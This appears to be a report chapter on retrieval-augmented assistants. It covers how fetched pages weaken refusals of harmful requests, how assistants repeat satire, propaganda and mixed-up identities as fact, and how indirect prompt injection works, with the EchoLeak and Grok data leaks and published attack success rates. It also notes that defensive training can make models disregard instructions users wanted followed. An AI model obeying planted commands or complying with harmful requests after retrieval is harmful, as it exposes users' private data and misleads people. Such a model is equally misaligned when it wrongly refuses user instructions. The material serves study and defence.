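When an assistant fetches a page for a harmful request, it has already started on the task. To test whether this makes a later refusal less likely, Nawal and colleagues delivered the same pages in different ways. The average score was 2.47 when the page's text was pasted into the request, 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool, and 2.44 when the user first asked only for the page to be fetched and made the harmful request in the next message.

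The two fetching versions used the same tool and pages, so the 0.22-point gap between them comes from the order of events. The gap appeared in seven of the eight models. The researchers call this commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse after it has acted on the harmful request by fetching a page for it. Fetching early removed only about a quarter of the increase over the score without a page.

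Splitting the exchange into two messages might also help by giving the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers put a harmless greeting before the usual combined request. Across six models, with pages that directly enabled the harmful act, the greeting lowered the average score by 0.10 points, while fetching early lowered it by 0.29. The researchers also pasted in the page with labels that made it look like tool output. Real fetching still gave higher scores in eight of nine models, so the labels were not the cause.

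In these experiments, the system prompt told the model to fetch any link before answering. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) instead let seven open models decide whether to fetch the page. Depending on the model, they fetched it for 7.8% to 89.9% of harmful requests, and for at least 95% of harmless requests to summarise the same page. The models appeared to react more to the requested action than to the topic. Replacing a harmful action with a neutral one changed the fetching rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for replacing a harmful topic.

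After the models fetched a page for a harmful request, 74.5% of their answers were harmful. A model inclined to help is more likely both to fetch the page and to answer, so this figure doesn't show that fetching caused the harm. The fetching rate can also be misleading, since Mistral-7B fetched pages for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from its own knowledge. The experiment with early fetching is better evidence of a causal effect because the researchers controlled the timing.

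### Length alone does not explain it

Some results suggest that longer inputs weaken refusals. An and colleagues found that models tended to give more unsafe answers as the number of passages grew. But Yu and colleagues found that a single document lowered refusals in Llama-3.2-3B, and that allowing up to four searches, with ten documents per search, lowered them only a little further.

Unrelated text is the better test of the effect of length, because it adds nothing relevant. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, all five models gave the fewest unsafe responses when the articles were unrelated to the question. Part of that safety came from the instruction to use only the documents. Under that instruction, a model can decline because an article about birds doesn't answer the question, which doesn't show that it recognised the danger.

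Nawal and colleagues had six models fetch a Wikipedia article about bicycles, then gave them a harmful request that didn't mention the article. The models' scores averaged about 1.74, close to their average of 1.80 with no page. Extra length by itself did not weaken refusals in these tests, though An and colleagues' results suggest it may strengthen the effect of relevant pages.

### Whether the safest models stay safest

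An and colleagues ranked models by safety with and without retrieval and found that the order changed little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at or near the top of both rankings, and Zephyr, a model with its safety training removed, was last in both. The researchers concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably be the safest with it. If so, a deployer could choose the safest model from tests run without retrieval.

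Gemma-7B was an exception, rising from sixth place in safety without retrieval to second with it, partly because it was bad at reading the retrieved passages. To investigate the rise, An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions, each with passages that contained the answer. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often stating wrongly that the passages contained nothing relevant. Every other model answered at least 63.6% correctly and refused fewer than 5%.

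In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B were the safest two of five models with and without documents, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from third to last when the documents contained the answer or were about the same subject. Ordinary safety scores can therefore help a deployer narrow the choice of models, but models with similar scores may behave very differently once they receive retrieved pages.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models that did better on harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. They had predicted the opposite, that models better at using documents would be more dangerous with them. Because they tested only five models, this is weak evidence that capability and safety improve together.

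### Larger and newer models

Retrieval weakens refusals less in larger models. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 with and without Wikipedia. On SafeArena, a list of harmful requests, retrieval lowered the refusal rate of the 1-billion-parameter model from 82% to 24%, and that of the 27-billion-parameter model from 91% to 70%. On another such list, the drop was 31 percentage points for the smallest model and 6 for the largest.

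Commercial models also varied. In An and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents and 0.7% with safe passages, while GPT-4o did so for 3.6% and 11.4%. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages raised the average score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

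Nawal and colleagues left requests for copyrighted text out of those averages because the warning pages usually discussed copyright enforcement, not the work that the user wanted. For these requests, the pages made four of the six models much less harmful, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of matching subjects, but it means that the small rises do not describe every kind of request. Fetching the page early made five of six commercial models safer, by 0.04 to 0.31 points, but made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful by 0.37 points.

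None of these commercial models dates from 2026. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested newer ones in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, but they tested whole agents, not retrieval alone. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first directly and then through five scientific agents, each of which adds its own instructions and software to a model. A request counted against a system if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. The table shows the change from the model alone, in percentage points, when the researchers submitted the requests as written.

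| Agent software | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent raised the share of requests that produced harm from 2% to 72%, so a 2026 test can still find a very large effect. With GPT-6-Luna, no agent raised that share. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The effect generally declined across the four models, which is encouraging, but the results cover only one company's models and one scientific field. Lee and colleagues could not tell which part of the agent software caused the increases, so the table doesn't show how GPT-6-Luna would respond to a relevant web page.

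### Remedies and the harm that remains

The simplest remedy is to add a safety instruction to the prompt. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check their answers afterwards. For Llama's web agents, this raised refusals on SafeArena from 61–62% to 79–82%, about the same as without retrieval. For one of Mistral's web agents, refusals fell from 57% to 55%. In their follow-up study, Nawal and colleagues put warnings in the system prompt, the tool's description or both. The warnings reduced how often models fetched pages for harmful requests by an average of 14.2 percentage points, but with both warnings, models still fetched pages for 6% to 72% of these requests.

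Filtering pages worked poorly. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the pages from their first study, and it flagged 39.4% of those that directly enabled the harmful act and 18.8% of the warning pages. A page can help weaken a refusal without breaking any content rule, so a filter that checks only the page has little to detect.

Checking the user's request worked much better. The same filter flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when they were checked alone, and 86.1% when each was checked together with the page. But when the researchers replaced the harmful requests with a neutral request to summarise the same pages, it flagged only 35.0% of the pairs. A good request filter would therefore stop most of the openly harmful requests in these experiments before retrieval began, but it offers less protection when the request looks harmless. The filter flagged none of 488 harmless trivia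 questions paired with pages, though trivia questions are too easy a test of how often it would block legitimate users.

Another approach is to shorten what the model receives. In six models, the share of answers scoring 3 or more was 22.2% without pages and 46.9% with full pages. Replacing the pages with GPT-4o summaries reduced the share to 38.9%, while supplying only the five most relevant chunks reduced it to 45.4%. Both methods keep the page's subject, and the second selects the text that best matches the harmful request.

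Filtering the finished answer reduced the share of harmful answers after a tool fetch from 46.4% to 5.1%. With the same filter and no retrieval, the share was 3.6%. The filter's false-positive rate was also higher after a fetch, at 21–25% compared with 7–9% without a page, so users would lose more acceptable answers.

Fetching the page before the model sees the request had no such drawback in the tests. On harmless trivia questions, it raised average accuracy across seven models from 68.5% to 85.0%, perhaps because the models no longer had to fetch a page and answer a question at the same time. Software could do this for a pasted link by withholding the user's question until the page has arrived, but not easily for a web search, because the search query depends on the question.

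Developers can also train the model to use retrieval safely. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for safe search queries and for useful, safe answers, and penalises unsafe queries. This training cut harmful outputs by more than 90% relative to an agent trained only to be useful, and kept accuracy about the same. The result does not show that the trained agent is as safe as a model without search. *SafeSearch* tested models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and left unrestricted web search for later work.

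## Harmful answers drawn from satire, gaps and mixed-up sources

An assistant can also give a harmful answer to someone who asks for nothing dangerous. The user asks an ordinary or slightly odd question, and the assistant finds a matching page and repeats its content. The answer is false because the page is a joke, out of date, or about someone else.

### How a faithful summary goes wrong

A harmful answer often begins with the user's question. "How many rocks should I eat?" is unusual, and it assumes that the right number is more than zero. False assumptions like this can mislead even assistants that otherwise do well. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked assistants with live search about the day's BBC News stories. Four leading models answered 88–96% of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added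 one false detail to each question, accuracy fell to between 19% for GPT-5 and 70% for Grok 4. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

An odd question may also fall into a data void, a subject on which the web has little or no reliable material. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in ordinary search engines in 2019, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* applies the idea to chatbots. Serious writers have little reason to discuss how many rocks to eat, so the best-matching pages come from people with another purpose, such as making a joke.

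Finally, the summary may drop the signs that would have warned a human reader. Someone who opens a satirical website sees its name and the headlines around the article, while the model may receive only the article's text. A page's date can also be lost. Assistants named Francis as the current pope months after his death, according to Particle News' *Global study finds AI assistants misstate news in nearly half of responses*. They may have used an old page or relied on their training data.

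A chatbot can also attribute a claim to a publication that never made it. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI presented the claim as reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

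### Google's launch of AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that appear above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, responded in a blog post that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, but that some odd and inaccurate overviews were real.

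Before launch, Google had tested the feature by trying to provoke bad answers, evaluating samples of typical queries and running it on a share of real searches. The samples were unlikely to include the query about rocks, because almost nobody had asked it before.

Reid attributed the rocks answer to a data void. There was little serious writing on the subject, but a maker of geological software had republished satire about it on its website. Gizmodo's *Google Explains Why It Suggested Adding Glue to Your Pizza* names The Onion as one source of such jokes. The overview linked correctly to the software company's page. Appearing there may have made the joke harder to recognise, since a geology company looks like a sensible source on rocks.

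The glue advice is harder to explain by a lack of good pages, because plenty of cooks have written seriously about pizza. The system used a joke from a discussion forum instead, and Reid listed forum jokes as a separate problem. Google's answers later repeated the glue advice from news coverage of the mistake. The rarity of a question is also a weak excuse. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* points out that Google promotes the feature for elaborate requests that few people have made before, such as a week of microwave meals for a student on a budget.

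Google made more than a dozen changes. It showed overviews for fewer nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, restricted overviews where they had proved less helpful, and added further limits for health questions. The changes it described affect when the feature answers and which pages it uses, but not how the model interprets those pages.

Google also reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. This figure includes only the obscene, potentially harmful or otherwise forbidden content that Google found. It does not measure how often the answers were wrong. If, hypothetically, one answer in 1,000 were false, 7 million queries would produce 7,000 false answers, and the violation rate could still be as low as Google reported. Counting unique queries also leaves out how many people saw each answer. Reid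 wrote that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, Google's older highlighted extracts, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

Outside researchers have since measured part of what the figure omits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches and splits the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,474 medical overviews, which did worse. The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements that the researchers could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. The studies used different checking methods, so medicine may not account for the whole gap.

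The rocks answer would also have passed a check against its cited page, because the satire did recommend eating rocks. Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little bearing on whether the overview represented it accurately. Source credibility and summary accuracy therefore have to be improved separately.

### When facts about different people merge

A false answer can come from pages that are entirely true. If one page describes a musician and another describes a convicted criminal, a model that mistakes them for the same person will call the musician a criminal, which harms the musician.

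Microsoft's Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials in Tübingen for decades, as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These descriptions fitted defendants in cases he had reported on, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Copilot also gave out his address and phone number.

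Bernklau suspects that his court reporting caused the mix-up. This is plausible, because a search for his name would return articles about other people's crimes under his byline, which a human reader knows is the reporter's name. Outsiders cannot confirm the explanation without seeing which pages Copilot retrieved. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Microsoft removed the false statements only temporarily and that prosecutors declined to bring charges. Lawyers and judges run the same risk, since their names also appear beside other people's crimes.

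In a similar case in December 2025, a Google summary falsely stated that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and other offences. A First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert (The Canadian Press, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025). The information concerned another person, from Newfoundland, according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*. MacIsaac has since sued Google (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026).

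Assistants can also take numbers from the wrong source. Suzgun and colleagues asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but one assistant found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. Answers taken from a related but different source made up 32.7% of all errors in the study, and failures to find relevant material made up another 38.8%. Assistants answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages, and cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The search itself created a gap for these users, because a reliable article existed but the assistant did not reach it.

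### How often assistants get the news wrong

Audits of news answers produce very different error rates, largely because they use different kinds of question. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 broadcasters graded answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, instead tests whether assistants repeat particular falsehoods. The most recent rate it has published is in *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR ran its own test with NewsGuard, using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

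| Audit | Date | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 2025 | General news questions | 45% of answers had a significant problem |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Prompts about ten false claims | More than 28% of answers repeated the claim |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Details from the day's BBC stories, multiple choice | 4% to 31% wrong, depending on the model |
| NPR | July 2026 | 30 questions based on 15 false stories | About a quarter of chatbot answers did not clearly debunk the story |

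The EBU's 45% includes answers with sourcing problems as well as false ones. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong citations, and 20% had major accuracy errors. Some answers presented satire or opinion as fact, according to ASIS International, a security association. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The graders worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, so they knew the material well but also had an interest in the result.

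NewsGuard and NPR chose questions to which a false answer was already circulating, so their error rates will be higher than in everyday use. A Google spokesperson raised this objection to NPR's test and called its questions rare. Suzgun and colleagues probably found a lower error rate than in everyday use, because BBC stories are easy to find on the web and multiple choice helps a model that is unsure. When the researchers removed the answer options in a follow-up test, accuracy dropped by 16–17 percentage points on average.

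The product around the model also matters. In NPR's test, Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false stories, while the summaries in Microsoft's Bing mostly failed to. NPR also checked ordinary search results, counting a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, complete failures were less common in chatbots than in search engines, but more common in the summaries above search results.

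Turning off web search would not solve the problem. The models that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered 89–97% of the news questions correctly with web search, but only 51–61% without it.

### Declining to answer or repeating a falsehood

An assistant that finds no reliable page could say so and decline to answer, and assistants used to do this more often. In August 2024, ten leading assistants declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's prompts and repeated the false claim in 18% of cases. A year later, they declined none and repeated the false claim in 35% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which let assistants answer questions about recent events.

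The headline leaves out that good answers increased as well. Subtracting both kinds of failure leaves 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, which agrees with the report in The Decoder that debunking improved. Whether assistants became better overall therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. Suppose a good answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a false answer costs one point. The score per 100 prompts is then almost unchanged:

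2024: 51 − 18 = 33

2025: 65 − 35 = 30

If each false answer subtracts two points, the score falls from 15 to −5. The heavier penalty makes sense for a question about medicine or someone's criminal record, but a user comparing accounts of a news story might prefer an imperfect answer to none.

The rise from 18% to 35% compares two single months, and the false claims tested change with the news, so some of the rise may reflect changes in the news rather than in the assistants. NewsGuard's failure rate, which includes refusals, was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July had fewer fast-moving stories, so fact-checkers had more time to publish before the assistants searched.

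Some companies now withhold AI summaries for certain searches. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed overviews for 13.7% of trending searches, and markedly less often on politically sensitive topics. Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the queries that NPR reported to it as failures. But a user who gets no summary still has the search results, and for some of NPR's questions the relevant results contained only the falsehood.

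An assistant can also answer and explain how weak the evidence is. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no audited data to support them. Such a warning helps most at the top of the answer. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat may not achieve much after the answer has repeated the falsehood several times.

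### Propaganda written for assistants

Some of the material that fills data voids may be there on purpose. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in early 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text so that language models learn it in training or retrieve it in a search.

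Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that the tactic works. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which found in March 2025 that ten leading assistants repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. There is also evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, told a meeting in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But people who run such campaigns have reason to exaggerate their success, and NewsGuard sells a product that protects assistants against false claims.

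*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports much lower rates. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Of those 34, 14 came from five NewsGuard prompts and 20 from five prompts that matched obscure details in Pravda stories. The other three prompts, about widely debunked claims, produced none. The researchers conclude that assistants cite these sites because reliable pages are missing. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

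The low rates are good evidence that the network has not corrupted assistants' answers in general, though the test was small, with 13 prompts on one day. The pattern of citations is weaker evidence about motive. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links across all kinds of question, but a campaign that works through web search would succeed mainly on obscure subjects, where its pages have little competition. The pattern would therefore look the same whether or not the network was targeting assistants. Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, also sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings.

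A propagandist can even create the gap. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and reported his death in Ukraine. No reliable outlet had written about him because he did not exist, so for a time the false story was the only one available. Sadeghi reports that two chatbots repeated the story as fact.

Other findings suggest that the Pravda network is only part of the problem. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18%, but only two links to the network. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, but in 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Sadeghi reports that when some chatbots stopped citing the network, they repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. Blocking known sites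 therefore removes some bad sources but does not stop chatbots from repeating the same falsehoods.

Missing pages do not fully explain these failures. A post on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter describes how OpenAI's o3 model cited Pravda for two of seven prompts, even though it could state that Pravda was unreliable.

Missing pages are not the whole cause, because publishing a good one doesn't always fix the answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after publishing articles on them, and several models gave false answers both times.

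## Retrieved text that the assistant obeys as an instruction

The satirical and propaganda pages in the previous section misled assistants through their claims. A page can also contain a command addressed to the model, which the model may carry out as though the user had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection. Unlike the loss of refusals described earlier, it needs no harmful request. It can happen when a user asks a capable model for something ordinary, such as a summary, and the model reads a page where someone else has planted an instruction.

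*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of the problem. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an assistant retrieves text, an outsider with no access to the assistant can influence it by writing something it is likely to read. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications of their own. The text might reach the model through a search result, an email, or a passage the user copied from a website. Bing Chat could act on text that was invisible to the person viewing the page, so reading the page carefully would not have protected the user.

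Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, whereas jailbreaking is an attack by the user that may embarrass the company that built the model. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that developers who confuse the two often ignore injection because they think it only concerns chatbots giving out forbidden recipes.

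### Why a model follows a stranger's instruction

Developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is largely why people find assistants useful. This tendency extends to instructions in retrieved pages, because a page and the user's request share one context, and the model learns only through training to treat them differently based on the role tags that separate them.

An assistant sometimes has to act on instructions in retrieved text. A user who asks it to deal with her inbox wants it to act on her manager's request for a report by Friday, but not on a stranger's request for her bank details. The assistant has to decide whose instructions to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder.

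Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the site's software runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models lack that separation, so Greshake and colleagues compare processing a retrieved page to running a program that a stranger wrote.

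### What an attacker needs to steal data

A model that obeys a planted command can do only what the assistant around it allows. Willison lists three requirements for stealing data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

Suppose the hiker from the mushroom example connects her assistant to her email. The assistant can now summarise web pages, read her messages and send new ones. She asks it to summarise a blog post in which a stranger has planted a command to forward her private email to him. If the assistant obeys, the stranger receives her messages, and she may see only the summary.

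If the assistant can't access the user's mail, it can't leak her messages. But her conversation with the assistant and any notes about her in its memory may also be worth stealing, so a deployer who wants to keep private data out of reach has to consider those too.

Removing the blog post does not remove all untrusted content, because anyone who knows the hiker's email address can put text in her inbox. An email tool therefore gives the assistant both private data and untrusted content. To remove all untrusted content, the deployer would have to limit the assistant to material that outsiders cannot write, such as the hiker's own notes.

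If the assistant can still read the mail and the post but cannot send anything, the model may obey the command and look up her messages, but they stay in her conversation. It is hard to find every way the messages could be sent out. Willison notes that a tool can leak information through any request to an outside website, even if it has no email function.

These changes work by removing either the data an attacker could steal with a planted command or the means of sending it out. They don't make the model better at recognising such commands. A designer can check that the data or the means of sending it is missing by reviewing the assistant's tools and permissions, but no similar review can show how a model will respond to every page on the web.

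Other kinds of damage require fewer conditions. An agent that can delete files can do harm even if it has no way to send data out. Even an assistant with no access to private data and no tools beyond search can give its user a manipulated summary. Greshake and colleagues list several such manipulations, including recommending a fraudulent website and hiding a particular source.

Users often bring the three ingredients together themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. A single tool may also provide all three. The official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public posts that anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes. Willison argues that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools in ways the vendors did not choose.

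### EchoLeak and the Grok leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's email and documents, so it has access to a lot of private data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw that became known as EchoLeak. An outsider could obtain confidential data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, show that the attack got past several of Microsoft's protections in turn, including a classifier built to detect injected commands.

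The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had fixed it by the time the details appeared in June 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

An assistant can leak private data even if it is not connected to email. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa reported that an ordinary request to summarise a web page could cause xAI's assistant Grok to give away the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The user did not have to click on anything and received no warning. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, reports that xAI had learned of the flaw in June but had not acted, so the researchers withheld the full details. Earlier that week, another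 attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot give away a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

Such flaws keep returning partly because of how companies fix them. In June 2025, Willison listed 14 earlier examples in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The model could still obey a planted command, so the same kind of theft could happen again through a new route.

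These cases come from researchers, so they show that theft is possible but not how often criminals attempt it. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, again put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. The small number of known incidents is somewhat reassuring, but a victim who receives a normal-looking summary has little reason to report anything.

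### How often attacks succeed

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 45%. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In one coding test, 0.3% of the attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, and these successes were concentrated in 7 of the 40 scenarios (17.5%).

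That test is from the system card that Anthropic published for its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then made a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the stronger attacker's results and those of a browser test in which human experts' attacks had 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios. All the models could reason before answering. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

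| Model | Coding, no injection detector | Coding, with detector | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87%; 40 of 40 | 34.09%; 39 of 40 | 6.04%; 18 of 110 | 0.09%; 1 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 | 0.28%; 2 of 110 | 0% |

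The two tests differ in their attacks as well as their tasks. Anthropic's testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones, whereas the coding attacker had trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic considers the coding test far more permissive than real conditions, because real attackers do not know the system they are attacking and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This is a fair point about an attack on one company, but someone who plants a command on a popular page gets a new attempt with every assistant that reads it, and may not care which user falls victim.

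The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan's earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts, and the stronger one in 90.93%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The later browser results support that conclusion for the product with its safeguards on, at least against the attacks tested, but the coding results do not support extending it to agents in general.

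Fable 5.1's coding result also shows one safeguard undermining another. When a filter detects possible misuse for hacking, the software passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was bad at resisting the attacks. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, which suggests that roughly nine in ten of the diverted requests ended in a successful attack.

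Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. But the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack.

Results have improved sharply for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In February 2026, an attacker's first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in 2 of 14 scenarios. The attackers in the two tests may have differed, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

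OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. These scores cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's because the companies used different attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark covers several companies and uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in showing that the threat is serious, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4.

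### Training the model to rank its sources

One kind of defence trains the model to obey fewer planted commands. Developers give it examples in which a web page or tool result conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for keeping to the request. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) includes an early defence that changes the model itself. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea to a wider range of attacks with their "instruction hierarchy", a ranking like the chain of command described earlier. They reported minimal losses in the model's ordinary abilities.

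A major advantage of this training is that the assistant keeps all its functions. However, it can make the model too cautious, so that it disregards instructions the user wanted it to follow. More training data may not improve the model's resistance to attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of thousands of variations on one attack, which teach the model little about the others.

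Many products add a detector that inspects retrieved text before the model acts on it. In Anthropic's coding test, a detector cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Willison is suspicious of commercial detectors advertised as catching 95% of attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works. Published defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks generally do much worse when testers adapt their attacks to the defence.

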